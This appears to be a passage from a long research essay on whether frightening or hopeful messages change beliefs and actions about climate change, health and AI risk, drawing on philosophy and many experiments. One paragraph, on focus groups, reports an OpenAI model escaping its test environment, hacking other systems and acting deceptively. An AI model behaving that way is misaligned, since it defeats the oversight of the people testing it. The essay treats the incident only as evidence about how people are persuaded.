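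McKinnon has a stronger reply to people who say that they are unable to change. She borrows a definition from the philosopher David Estlund, who says that being able to do something means that you would tend to succeed if you tried and didn't give up. By this definition, someone who can't bring herself to try may still be able to change. Likewise, a researcher who quits after the third setback hasn't shown that she was unable to finish the project.

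A frightening forecast can also turn out to be wrong. McKinnon opens her article with a 2013 estimate that the Arctic could lose its summer sea ice as early as 2015, and that the methane released as the sea warmed would cost the world at least $60 trillion. The ice survived the summer of 2015. Anyone who had given up because of that date would have given up too early, though many other climate forecasts have held up.

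Darrel Moellendorf, another philosopher who writes about climate change, holds hope to a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks hope is rational only if the outcome has some minimum probability. In *Hope and Reasons*, he also distinguishes between hopes that are permitted and hopes that are required, in the way a promise can require someone to intend to keep it. In the ten-year project, a 10% chance may permit all five researchers to hope, but we would need a further argument to show that a researcher who despairs has done something wrong. Even if hope is required of her, Moellendorf adds, she may have an excuse for lacking it.

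Most philosophers side with McKinnon, according to *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, but some think despair has value. Menges and Altehenger argue in *The Value of Climate Despair* that it is an especially fitting way to recognise how bad things already are. This is convincing for irreversible losses, such as an extinct species, but less so for species that people could still save, because someone who has given up on those may be mistaken about what is possible.

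Despair doesn't always stop people from acting. McKinnon mentions someone who expects to fail but carries on because she promised a loved one, now dead, that she would never give up. In *How to Blow Up Climate Despair* (2024), the political scientist Benjamin McKean asks whether political action needs hope at all. A sense of duty might keep a team together just as well as hope, but people would need to have it before the setbacks came.

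### The case for fear

Hope can also make people passive. Bovens observes that peasants who keep hoping for a better harvest next year won't revolt. If the landlord is to blame for their hunger, anger might suit them better, since it directs attention to whoever is responsible. But angry people in the experiments tended to underestimate risks, so angry peasants might underestimate the danger from the landlord's soldiers.

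McQueen, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks hope is especially risky when it comes to climate change. People already have reasons to play down their own part in causing it, and they can hope that some new technology or a group of world leaders will solve it for them. She cites research in which people who daydreamed about a future they wanted, as if it had already arrived, did less to bring it about. This is a problem for Bovens, who recommends imagining success. He could reply that people should also imagine the steps needed to succeed, as the injured hiker has to. McQueen knew of no evidence about how often hopeful messages make people complacent, so her worry is plausible but unproven.

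She prefers the kind of fear Aristotle had in mind when he advised rulers to make distant dangers seem near so that citizens would stay on guard. Fear concentrates attention. When a bull charges, a pretty field with a single tree becomes a flat space with one place to hide. In her view, fearing well means judging the threat fairly accurately and staying ready to act against it.

Critics object that frightened citizens stop debating. During the anti-communist scare of the 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies presented Americans with a choice between destruction and conformity. McQueen replies that fear doesn't have to narrow the options like this. A politician who warns of a hostile neighbour can still ask people to choose among negotiations, sanctions, new alliances and military action.

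Aristotle thought that fear includes hope. He argued that fear makes people deliberate and that nobody deliberates about hopeless things, so frightened people must believe they might still escape. Overconfident people need to hear that others like them have suffered, and people who have wrongly given up need to hear what they could do. McQueen adds that they will need courage, because responding effectively to climate change will often be hard.

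McQueen is mainly concerned with people who haven't started to act, and Pettit with people who might stop, so they disagree less than they seem to. A minister who has never thought about laboratory leaks may need to be more afraid, whereas the ten-year team already knows the danger and needs a reason to continue after a bad year.

False hope and false fear aren't always equally serious mistakes. Defending religious faith, the philosopher William James asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". For most projects there is no such proof, because people can waste ten years on a false hope or miss a great success through a false fear. But Jonas has a good answer to James when false hope could lead to human extinction and false fear would only waste some money.

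### Existential hope

False fear can waste money, and it can also make people miss an extremely good future. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed the term "existential hope" for the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases the future's expected value. Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. An existential catastrophe is the opposite, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that expected value. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

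Their main example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts the expected value to 5 units. If people later escape, the expected value rises to 100, which is a eucatastrophe. If the last chance of escape disappears, it falls to zero, which counts as a second catastrophe.

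If the regime were so weak that escape was 95% likely, escaping would raise the expected value only from 95 to 100, too little to count as a eucatastrophe. A good event of this kind is a eucatastrophe only if it was unlikely beforehand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the origin of life was probably one, and that the rise of intelligence may have been another if it wasn't inevitable. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses how useful the idea is likely to be in practice. It can help people include very good outcomes when they compare precautions, since a rule like Jonas's gives those outcomes less weight.

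Existential hope in this sense is a probability, not a feeling. A historian living under the regime could correctly put the chance of escape at 5% and feel no hope, while a prisoner who had never thought about the odds could feel very hopeful. The feeling can still change the probability. If hope keeps dissidents organising for decades, it may raise the chance of escape from 1% to 5%. If they hope that the regime will collapse by itself, they may stop organising, and the chance may fall.

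## Frightening and hopeful messages about health and climate

Aristotle advised rulers to make distant dangers seem near, and health campaigners try to do the same with dangers such as lung cancer. Psychologists have tested fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade people by frightening them, since the 1950s. Climate researchers have recently compared them with more hopeful messages in very large trials. Most of these experiments measure whether people follow the advice, and hardly any check whether people's beliefs about the danger become more accurate.

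### Teeth and tetanus

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. All three contained the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice, but the most frightening one dwelt on pain and disease. A week later, the net share of students who had moved towards the recommended habits was 36% after the mildest lecture and 8% after the most frightening one.

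Janis and Feshbach thought frightened students had defended themselves against the lecture. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defences they identified. Anxious people may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker and reject the arguments, or forget the message and play down the danger.

Other experiments soon suggested the opposite. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* describes one by Howard Leventhal and his colleagues, in which a very frightening appeal persuaded more Yale students to get a free tetanus shot than a moderate one did. In *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Boster and Mongeau reviewed the conflicting results and called them "paradoxical". One obvious difference from the toothbrushing experiment is that a tetanus shot takes a few minutes, whereas people have to brush their teeth every day.

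### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation, building on Leventhal's work. Her theory, the extended parallel process model, describes what happens when, for example, a smoker sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet:

1. She judges the threat, meaning how bad the disease would be and how likely she is to get it. If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the picture.
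2. If it frightens her, she judges her efficacy, here whether giving up would protect her and whether she could manage it.
3. If she thinks the answer to both is yes, she deals with the danger by trying to give up. If not, she deals with her fear instead. She may hide the packet in a case, decide that the risk is exaggerated or get angry with the government.

Both responses make her feel better, but only quitting makes her safer. The theory also fits the wishful thinking of people in the Amsterdam experiments, who could do nothing to prevent the shock. If Witte is right, a more frightening message helps when people feel able to act and does harm when they don't.

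### How well fear appeals work

Health organisations disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they are ineffective.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. On average, the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message was closer to the advice than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

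Some kinds of message worked better than others:

| Message | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Includes a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| Very frightening, compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 |

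The last result comes from only 21 samples, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.34 and 0.24. The result doesn't confirm Janis and Feshbach's finding that too much fear does harm, but it also gives campaigners no reason to go beyond moderate fear.

It's also unclear how much of the persuasion came from fear. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the samples. In those, the frightening messages raised fear by a standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A picture of a diseased lung may also disgust people or teach them something new, and either could change their minds.

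### Do they harm people who feel powerless?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The health psychologists Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues disagreed in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018). They argued that fear appeals work only in "specific, rare circumstances", and that frightened people become defensive if they doubt they can act.

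Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argue in *Threatening communication* that a proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately, so that some people get both, some get one and some get neither, and has to measure behaviour. They found only six studies that met these conditions. In those studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

The effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement is weaker evidence against Kok and his colleagues than it seems. Their claim is about people who don't feel able to follow the advice, and many people who saw these messages probably did feel able to. People know they can fasten a seat belt, for example, even if a leaflet doesn't mention it.

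Some of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues included varied efficacy directly. In one on bulimia, the frightening message had an effect of 1.40 when efficacy was high and −0.60 when it was low, as Witte would predict, but each figure comes from only 22 people. A much larger anti-smoking experiment, with nearly 280 people for each figure, found an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and −0.01 when it was low. This suggests that frightening people who feel powerless is more often useless than harmful.

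The 2018 article drew seven published replies, many of them from researchers who study warnings on cigarette packets. Both sides eventually agreed that frightening messages have at best a small effect on people who doubt they can act, unless something also makes them more confident that they can. They still disagree about whether such messages do harm.

This is a bigger problem for climate change than for smoking. A smoker can greatly reduce her own risk by quitting, but nobody can do much about the climate alone, so people's sense of efficacy depends largely on what they expect others to do.

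### Doom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the messages or to a passage from a literary text. People then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share some climate information on social media. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page earned one tree, up to eight.

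| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Describing recent disasters in the person's own country | +2.3% |
| Policy support | Asking the person to write a letter to a child they know | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | Doom message | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) describes the doom message as scientific facts about the effects of climate change, presented in a "doom and gloom" style taken from real news reports. Even people who mostly didn't believe in climate change became more willing to share information after reading it. They were asked to share a practical tip rather than the doom message itself, namely that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%. Frightened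 people may have been glad to have something useful to tell others.

The doom message also lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. This group includes undecided people as well as sceptics, whom Vlasceanu and colleagues define as those below 35. They hadn't asked about people's beliefs beforehand and had to estimate them with a statistical model, so this result is less certain than the one on sharing. Average belief across the trial was 85.7, well above the range in which the message reduced support.

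People who read the doom message planted fewer trees than the control group. Three other messages had the same effect, including the letter to a child. These four messages also took the longest, so people may just have been tired of the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reduction remained, and five other messages seemed to increase planting.

Alternatively, reading about such an enormous problem may have made planting a tree seem pointless. This would be Witte's low efficacy. The researchers didn't test for it, but they could have by giving some people the doom message along with evidence that planting trees helps.

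### What moved Americans to act

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, while a control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots. Everyone could then act on climate change by joining a mailing list, promising to go on a march, signing a petition, writing to their representative, or donating money that the researchers had provided. The researchers put these responses on a common scale and grouped them into public, political and financial advocacy, with promises to fly less and eat less beef in a separate group.

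| What the message told people | Result compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Climate campaigns succeed, and taking part feels good | Public advocacy up 10 points, political advocacy up 6 |
| America's natural treasures are sacred, and climate change is tainting them | Financial advocacy up 6 points |
| Climate change will cost households more than they think, and acting together helps | Promises to change lifestyle up 6 points |
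| Disasters will hurt the most vulnerable people, and action can help | Less effective than the best messages |
| More and more Americans are angry about inaction | Gain in financial advocacy too small to rule out chance |
| Americans share responsibility for past emissions | No effect on any kind of advocacy |
| Climate action brings jobs and better health | No effect on any kind of advocacy |

The message about successful campaigns was the most consistent. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists, helped get climate measures into American law, and it said that acting would make people happier and connect them with others. In follow-up experiments, the evidence of success and the promise of good feelings worked better together than either did alone.

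The other results don't clearly show that hope works better than fear. The message about jobs and health was cheerful but had no effect. The message about household costs was mostly bad news, and the one about sacred landscapes was designed to give people a sense of loss, yet both were among the most effective. Many of the successful messages mentioned acting together, which could have made people feel that action would work. It could also have reminded them of marches and petitions just before the researchers asked about them.

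*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports another large comparison, in which telling people the size of their own carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote carbon footprint calculators.

None of the 17 messages frightened people without also suggesting something they could do. The 63-country trial had a doom message but no version of it with a solution added. Neither trial settles the dispute over fear and efficacy, because neither varied the two separately in otherwise identical messages.

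The gains may also be short-lived. When Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later, they found no difference between the control group and those who had seen any of the messages. Only about a quarter replied, too few to rule out a lasting effect.

### When good news makes people relax

McQueen worried that hopeful messages about climate change would make people complacent. Hornsey and Fielding tested one in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016). Some people read that the world was making progress in reducing carbon emissions, and others read that it wasn't. The good news made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it motivated them less to cut emissions than the bad news did.

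This is consistent with the success of the message about winning campaigns, because the two kinds of good news affect readers differently. In Witte's terms, news of progress on emissions makes the threat seem smaller without showing readers that they can do anything about it. A story about activists who changed the law makes joining them seem worthwhile, while the threat seems as large as before.

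When good news means a danger has shrunk, people can reasonably spend less effort on it. But carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere like water in a bath with the tap running, so the problem can keep getting worse even while emissions fall. Someone who relaxes because emissions have fallen a little has misunderstood how much danger remains.

The experiment measured motivation right after people read the news, so it can't show what would happen after years of bad news, when the distress that motivates people at first might wear them out. Pettit's argument for hope is about people who have to keep going for years.

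### Inoculation against climate doom

Some researchers want to protect people from doom messages through psychological inoculation. This means warning people that someone may try to manipulate them and showing them weak examples of the manipulation, so that they recognise it later.

*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) tested this on 521 British adults. About half watched a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". The rest watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed containing four doom headlines, four standard climate headlines and four unrelated ones. Afterwards they rated how manipulative each climate headline was, from 1 to 7.

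| | Drawing video | Inoculation video |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness of doom headlines | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Manipulativeness of standard headlines | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Doom headlines shared per person | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Intention to act, from 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The inoculation didn't make people more cynical about climate news in general, since their ratings of the standard headlines hardly changed. It worked about equally well on left-wing and right-wing people, although right-wing people found both kinds of headline more manipulative to begin with.

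O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people's intentions to act for the environment were 0.13 points lower for each extra point of manipulation they saw in the doom headlines. They suggest that doom messages may put people off acting, but their experiment gives a reason to doubt this. The inoculation made doom headlines seem nearly one point more manipulative, so if that feeling put people off, intentions should have dropped by about 0.12 points. They rose slightly instead, and a study of 521 people would probably have detected a drop that large. A simpler explanation is that people who care little about climate change both distrust the headlines and plan to do less.

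The video taught people about emotional wording, and the results show that they at least became more suspicious of alarming language. It is harder to say whether they learned to spot exaggeration, because they rated how manipulative each headline was, not whether it was accurate. Someone who had learned to distrust words like "apocalypse" would have given the same ratings as someone who had learned to check claims against the evidence.

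Suspicion of alarming headlines helps if they are usually exaggerated but does harm if they are sometimes right. A better test would include both true and false headlines, each in calm and alarming tones. If inoculated people became more suspicious only of the false headlines, they would have learned to judge accuracy. If they became more suspicious of alarming headlines, true or false, the training would prevent some false alarms but make people miss some real warnings.

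### Sharing, belief, policy support and costly action

A campaigner who tests a message on one outcome can easily be wrong about the others. Sharing is the easiest to measure because social media companies count it automatically, but it depends heavily on local habits. In the 63-country trial, the proportion of people willing to share ranged from 17.6% in Latvia to 93.3% in Kenya, though belief in climate change differed very little between countries. A campaigner who measured only sharing would have chosen the doom message and missed that it made undecided people less supportive of climate policies.

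Belief in climate change was already high in most places, so it had little room to rise. The messages that raised it worked best on people who were unsure. But raising belief may not produce much action. In the control group studied by Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues, liberals scored 80.7 out of 100 on belief and conservatives 74.2, yet liberals planted 5.02 trees on average and conservatives 5.09. Many conservatives were evidently willing to help the environment without being convinced about climate change, so a campaigner could ask them to plant trees without first trying to change their minds.

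Support for policies was easier to shift across the political spectrum. Writing a letter for a child to read in 25 years raised support among people at nearly every level of belief, but in the American trial it did not increase political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives. People may sincerely tell a researcher that they support a policy and still not contact a politician about it.

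The message about winning campaigns did best on public and political advocacy overall, but other messages worked best for actions that took effort or money. Among the Americans, 41% of the control group wrote to their representative. The message that described protecting the environment as patriotic raised this figure the most, to about 47%. The message about sacred landscapes raised donations the most, by about 7% of the maximum people could give.

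Health researchers have the same difficulty, and they often leave demanding actions out of their studies. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and, unlike Leventhal's experiment at Yale, found no difference.

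Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a linked study in which behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how the climate messages would affect Americans. The scientists predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. Campaigners who want people to do something difficult therefore need to test their messages on that action, and to test again after the first impression has faded.

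## Frightening and hopeful messages about AI

The most direct comparison of frightening and hopeful messages about AI comes from Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on AI risk or to join a control group, a much smaller sample than the tens of thousands of participants in the climate trials.

All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the dangers. The hopeful one described promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one started with fear and moved on to hope. The hope was that people could deal with the danger. None of the articles promised that AI would cure diseases or make readers rich.

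| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How great is the existential risk from AI? | The fearful article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three articles raised support, and the hopeful one scored highest, but the differences between articles could be chance |
| Should some AI development pause for six months? | The fearful article raised support most |
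| Will you read or talk more about the risks? | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised people's intentions a little |

Nine percent of people who read the fearful article called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people and 6 people. The fearful article also cut the share who called the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's.

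### Why hope did as well as fear on regulation

Roniger asked people how the article made them feel, how credible they found it and how well they thought regulation would work. She used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through each of these factors. The frightening article made people more afraid, and people who were more afraid rated the risk higher. But people also found that article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear.

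Frightened people were more supportive of regulation, yet support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. They thought regulation was more likely to work, and this belief seems to have made up for their lower fear. Believing that an action will work matters in a similar way in health campaigns. People who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause, however, perhaps because stopping seems less necessary if work on reducing the danger is going well.

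These explanations are less certain than the results in the table. Roniger randomly assigned the articles, but couldn't randomly assign how credible people found them or how much faith they had in regulators. Someone who already trusts the government may believe an article about successful regulation and would have supported a new agency anyway. A German telephone survey of 1,506 people, reported in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), has the same limitation. It found that support for legal rules on AI was strongly linked to whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. This suggests that people judge the remedy as well as the danger, but it can't show which opinion came first.

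There was also only one article for each emotion, and Roniger wrote all three. She acknowledges that they must have differed in other ways. Perhaps the hopeful article had better examples. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis, so she asks readers to treat the results with some caution. The study is best treated as an early result that should be repeated, but most later researchers have asked different questions.

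### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI warnings worry more that they distract people from other risks than that they frighten them. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for more discussion of the risks AI poses today.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this worry in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated various risks.

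The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
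| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, a rise of 0.18, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance. It is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it did not recur among the 4,800 Americans in the June experiment. Judging by the p-value they report, the June result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

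So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people stop caring about biased software. But people could rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Editors and ministers might still neglect present harms because of a scare about extinction, even if the public worried about both.

People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones, but they expected the two to matter about equally if they happened. The second result is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Either the ten-point scale was too coarse to express the difference, or people weren't really imagining extinction when they answered.

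### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about harms closer to home rather than extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling.

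Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Each theme also had only three messages, so one that scored badly could pull down the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality scored very badly.

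Some message also has to come last in a ranking, even if every message on the list would have persuaded people. Roniger's fearful article, which was about catastrophic risk, did change opinions. People can also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

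An informal poll gives another reason to distrust ratings of how compelling a message is. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Nathan Young and a co-author gave about 500 people one of eleven arguments about AI and asked for the probability of human extinction or serious disempowerment before and after. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling. The real arguments raised people's probabilities by only about 1.3% on average, and 65% of people didn't change their answer.

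The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven at raising participants' estimates of the risk. It included the experts' own estimate of around 5%, which was lower than the 24% participants had started with on average. Lowering one's estimate after hearing what experts think is quite sensible. The argument may have been the most informative of the eleven, even though a campaigner would call it a failure.

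### Making the danger seem real

Campaigners can try to make a remote danger easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. A story about one victim doesn't show how common such victims are, so using one looks like a way to exploit probability neglect.

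A real incident is different, because it is also evidence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups that the consultancy Engagious ran with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the script instead described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

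The incident may not fully explain why people changed their minds, because the consultancy had also rewritten other parts of the script between the rounds, and focus groups are small. If the incident did persuade people, they had a better reason to change their minds than the readers of a vivid story had. They could still have overreacted, because one escape shows only that escapes can happen. To judge how worried to be, they would also need to know how many models had been tested and how hard the escape was to stop.

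The participants supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This counts against the idea that campaigners have to frighten people before they can win their support. A second script, which promised that AI would bring miraculous gains in health and wealth, was ineffective. This kind of hope is quite different from the hope in Roniger's article, and researchers who compare "hopeful" messages should say which kind they mean.

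Convincing people of the danger doesn't necessarily make them do much about it. In a poll of 3,008 American voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters who think extinction is likely but don't prioritize AI might be in despair, might think extinction is centuries away, or might just have given the pollster a casual answer.

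*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports a clearer case with a more ordinary risk. Parents who were told that unrestricted AI tools might erode children's mathematical skills came to believe it and became more supportive of restrictions for everybody. Yet they wanted the tools for their own children as much as before, perhaps because they feared that their child would fall behind classmates who kept using AI. Measuring only private behaviour would have missed the message's effect on their support for restrictions.

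### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of the physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

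Eighty-nine people twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 54 people gave the same answer both times. The survey offered seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoint of the range that contains the median. A few people moving up a range can therefore raise the reported median by 20 points.

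People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Knowledge of AI risk beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have had more to learn or been less able to spot weak points in the argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better judges of Kestin's objections, but only two experts changed their answer.

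The audience was not typical, because they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book that predicts everyone's death. Their average estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%, although they weren't asked to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, but the matched results include only half of them. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unimpressed, the figures exaggerate the effect.

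The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimate, even anonymously, because they felt they ought to after hearing a speaker argue for a high one. Kestin and Soares could have asked half the audience for an estimate on the way in and the other half on the way out, so that at least nobody would remember an earlier answer. To find out whether the argument itself was persuasive, they would have had to randomly assign people to this talk or a different one, perhaps by someone who thinks the danger is small.

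*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did assign people at random. It mainly tested whether describing AI as thinking and deciding affects people's views, and found little effect. But it also gave 97 of its 815 participants a packet of articles about catastrophic risk, which compared AI to nuclear weapons and warned that time was running out. Their views changed substantially. This is better evidence than the Harvard survey that a warning can shift opinion in one sitting, though the packet combined arguments, fear and urgency, and any of these could have caused the change.

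Average confidence also rose at Harvard, most of all among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But people can also become more confident of something false. An hour with a persuasive speaker who believed AI was harmless might have made the same newcomers equally confident that it was.

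### How to test whether a message makes people more accurate

Nearly all these studies measured opinions within about an hour of the message. None can show whether people's beliefs became more accurate, since nobody can score forecasts of extinction. Researchers could instead ask about nearer events, such as whether a particular company will report a serious accident or an AI system will pass a certain test by June.

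They could set up the trial like this:

1. Several writers turn the same set of facts into at least five frightening articles, five hopeful ones and five neutral ones. Half the articles of each kind include evidence that a safeguard works.
2. The researchers assign people at random to read one article. Another group reads about something unrelated to AI.
3. Everyone gives probabilities for events that will be settled within six months. Some of the events would be alarming and some welcome, and a few have nothing to do with AI.
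4. People forecast again a month later, and the researchers score all the forecasts once the results are in.

With five articles per emotion, one badly written article can't decide the result. Varying the evidence about safeguards separately would show whether fear works only when people think something can be done, which the climate trials left open. The unrelated article is a placebo. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used a placebo in two experiments where people co-wrote stories with an AI about how a policy failure might affect their own lives. In both experiments, these participants felt much closer to the risk than people who co-wrote stories about something irrelevant. Their policy views shifted a lot on satellite security but hardly at all on science funding. A trial on AI should therefore cover several AI risks before anyone draws a general conclusion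 about fear.

The usual way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each event has a 20% chance, readers of the neutral articles say 20%, and frightened readers say 40%. The neutral group will score 0.16 on average and the frightened group 0.20, so fear has made people less accurate. If the events had a 40% chance instead, the frightened group would be more accurate by the same margin.

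The frightened group will also score better by luck whenever an unlikely event happens, so the researchers need many questions. In this example, they would need about 125 unrelated events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting more people wouldn't help much, because everyone is forecasting the same events. Each person could answer 15 questions from the full list. If fear changed forecasts by less than 20 points, the list might have to be much longer.

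Readers' estimates for the welcome and unrelated events would help to show how a frightening article had changed their expectations. If they expected more accidents, fewer medical advances and more bad weather, the article had probably just made them gloomy. They would have learned something if they had raised their estimates mainly for the accidents that later happened.

The same trial could measure choices. The researchers could give each person $10, which they would lose if a particular accident happened, and offer to insure it for $2. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 20%. Someone who overestimates the risk might still buy it when she should, like the frightened minister. The researchers could ask separately about support for regulation to see whether the article had persuaded people. The most persuasive article might well do badly on the other two measures.

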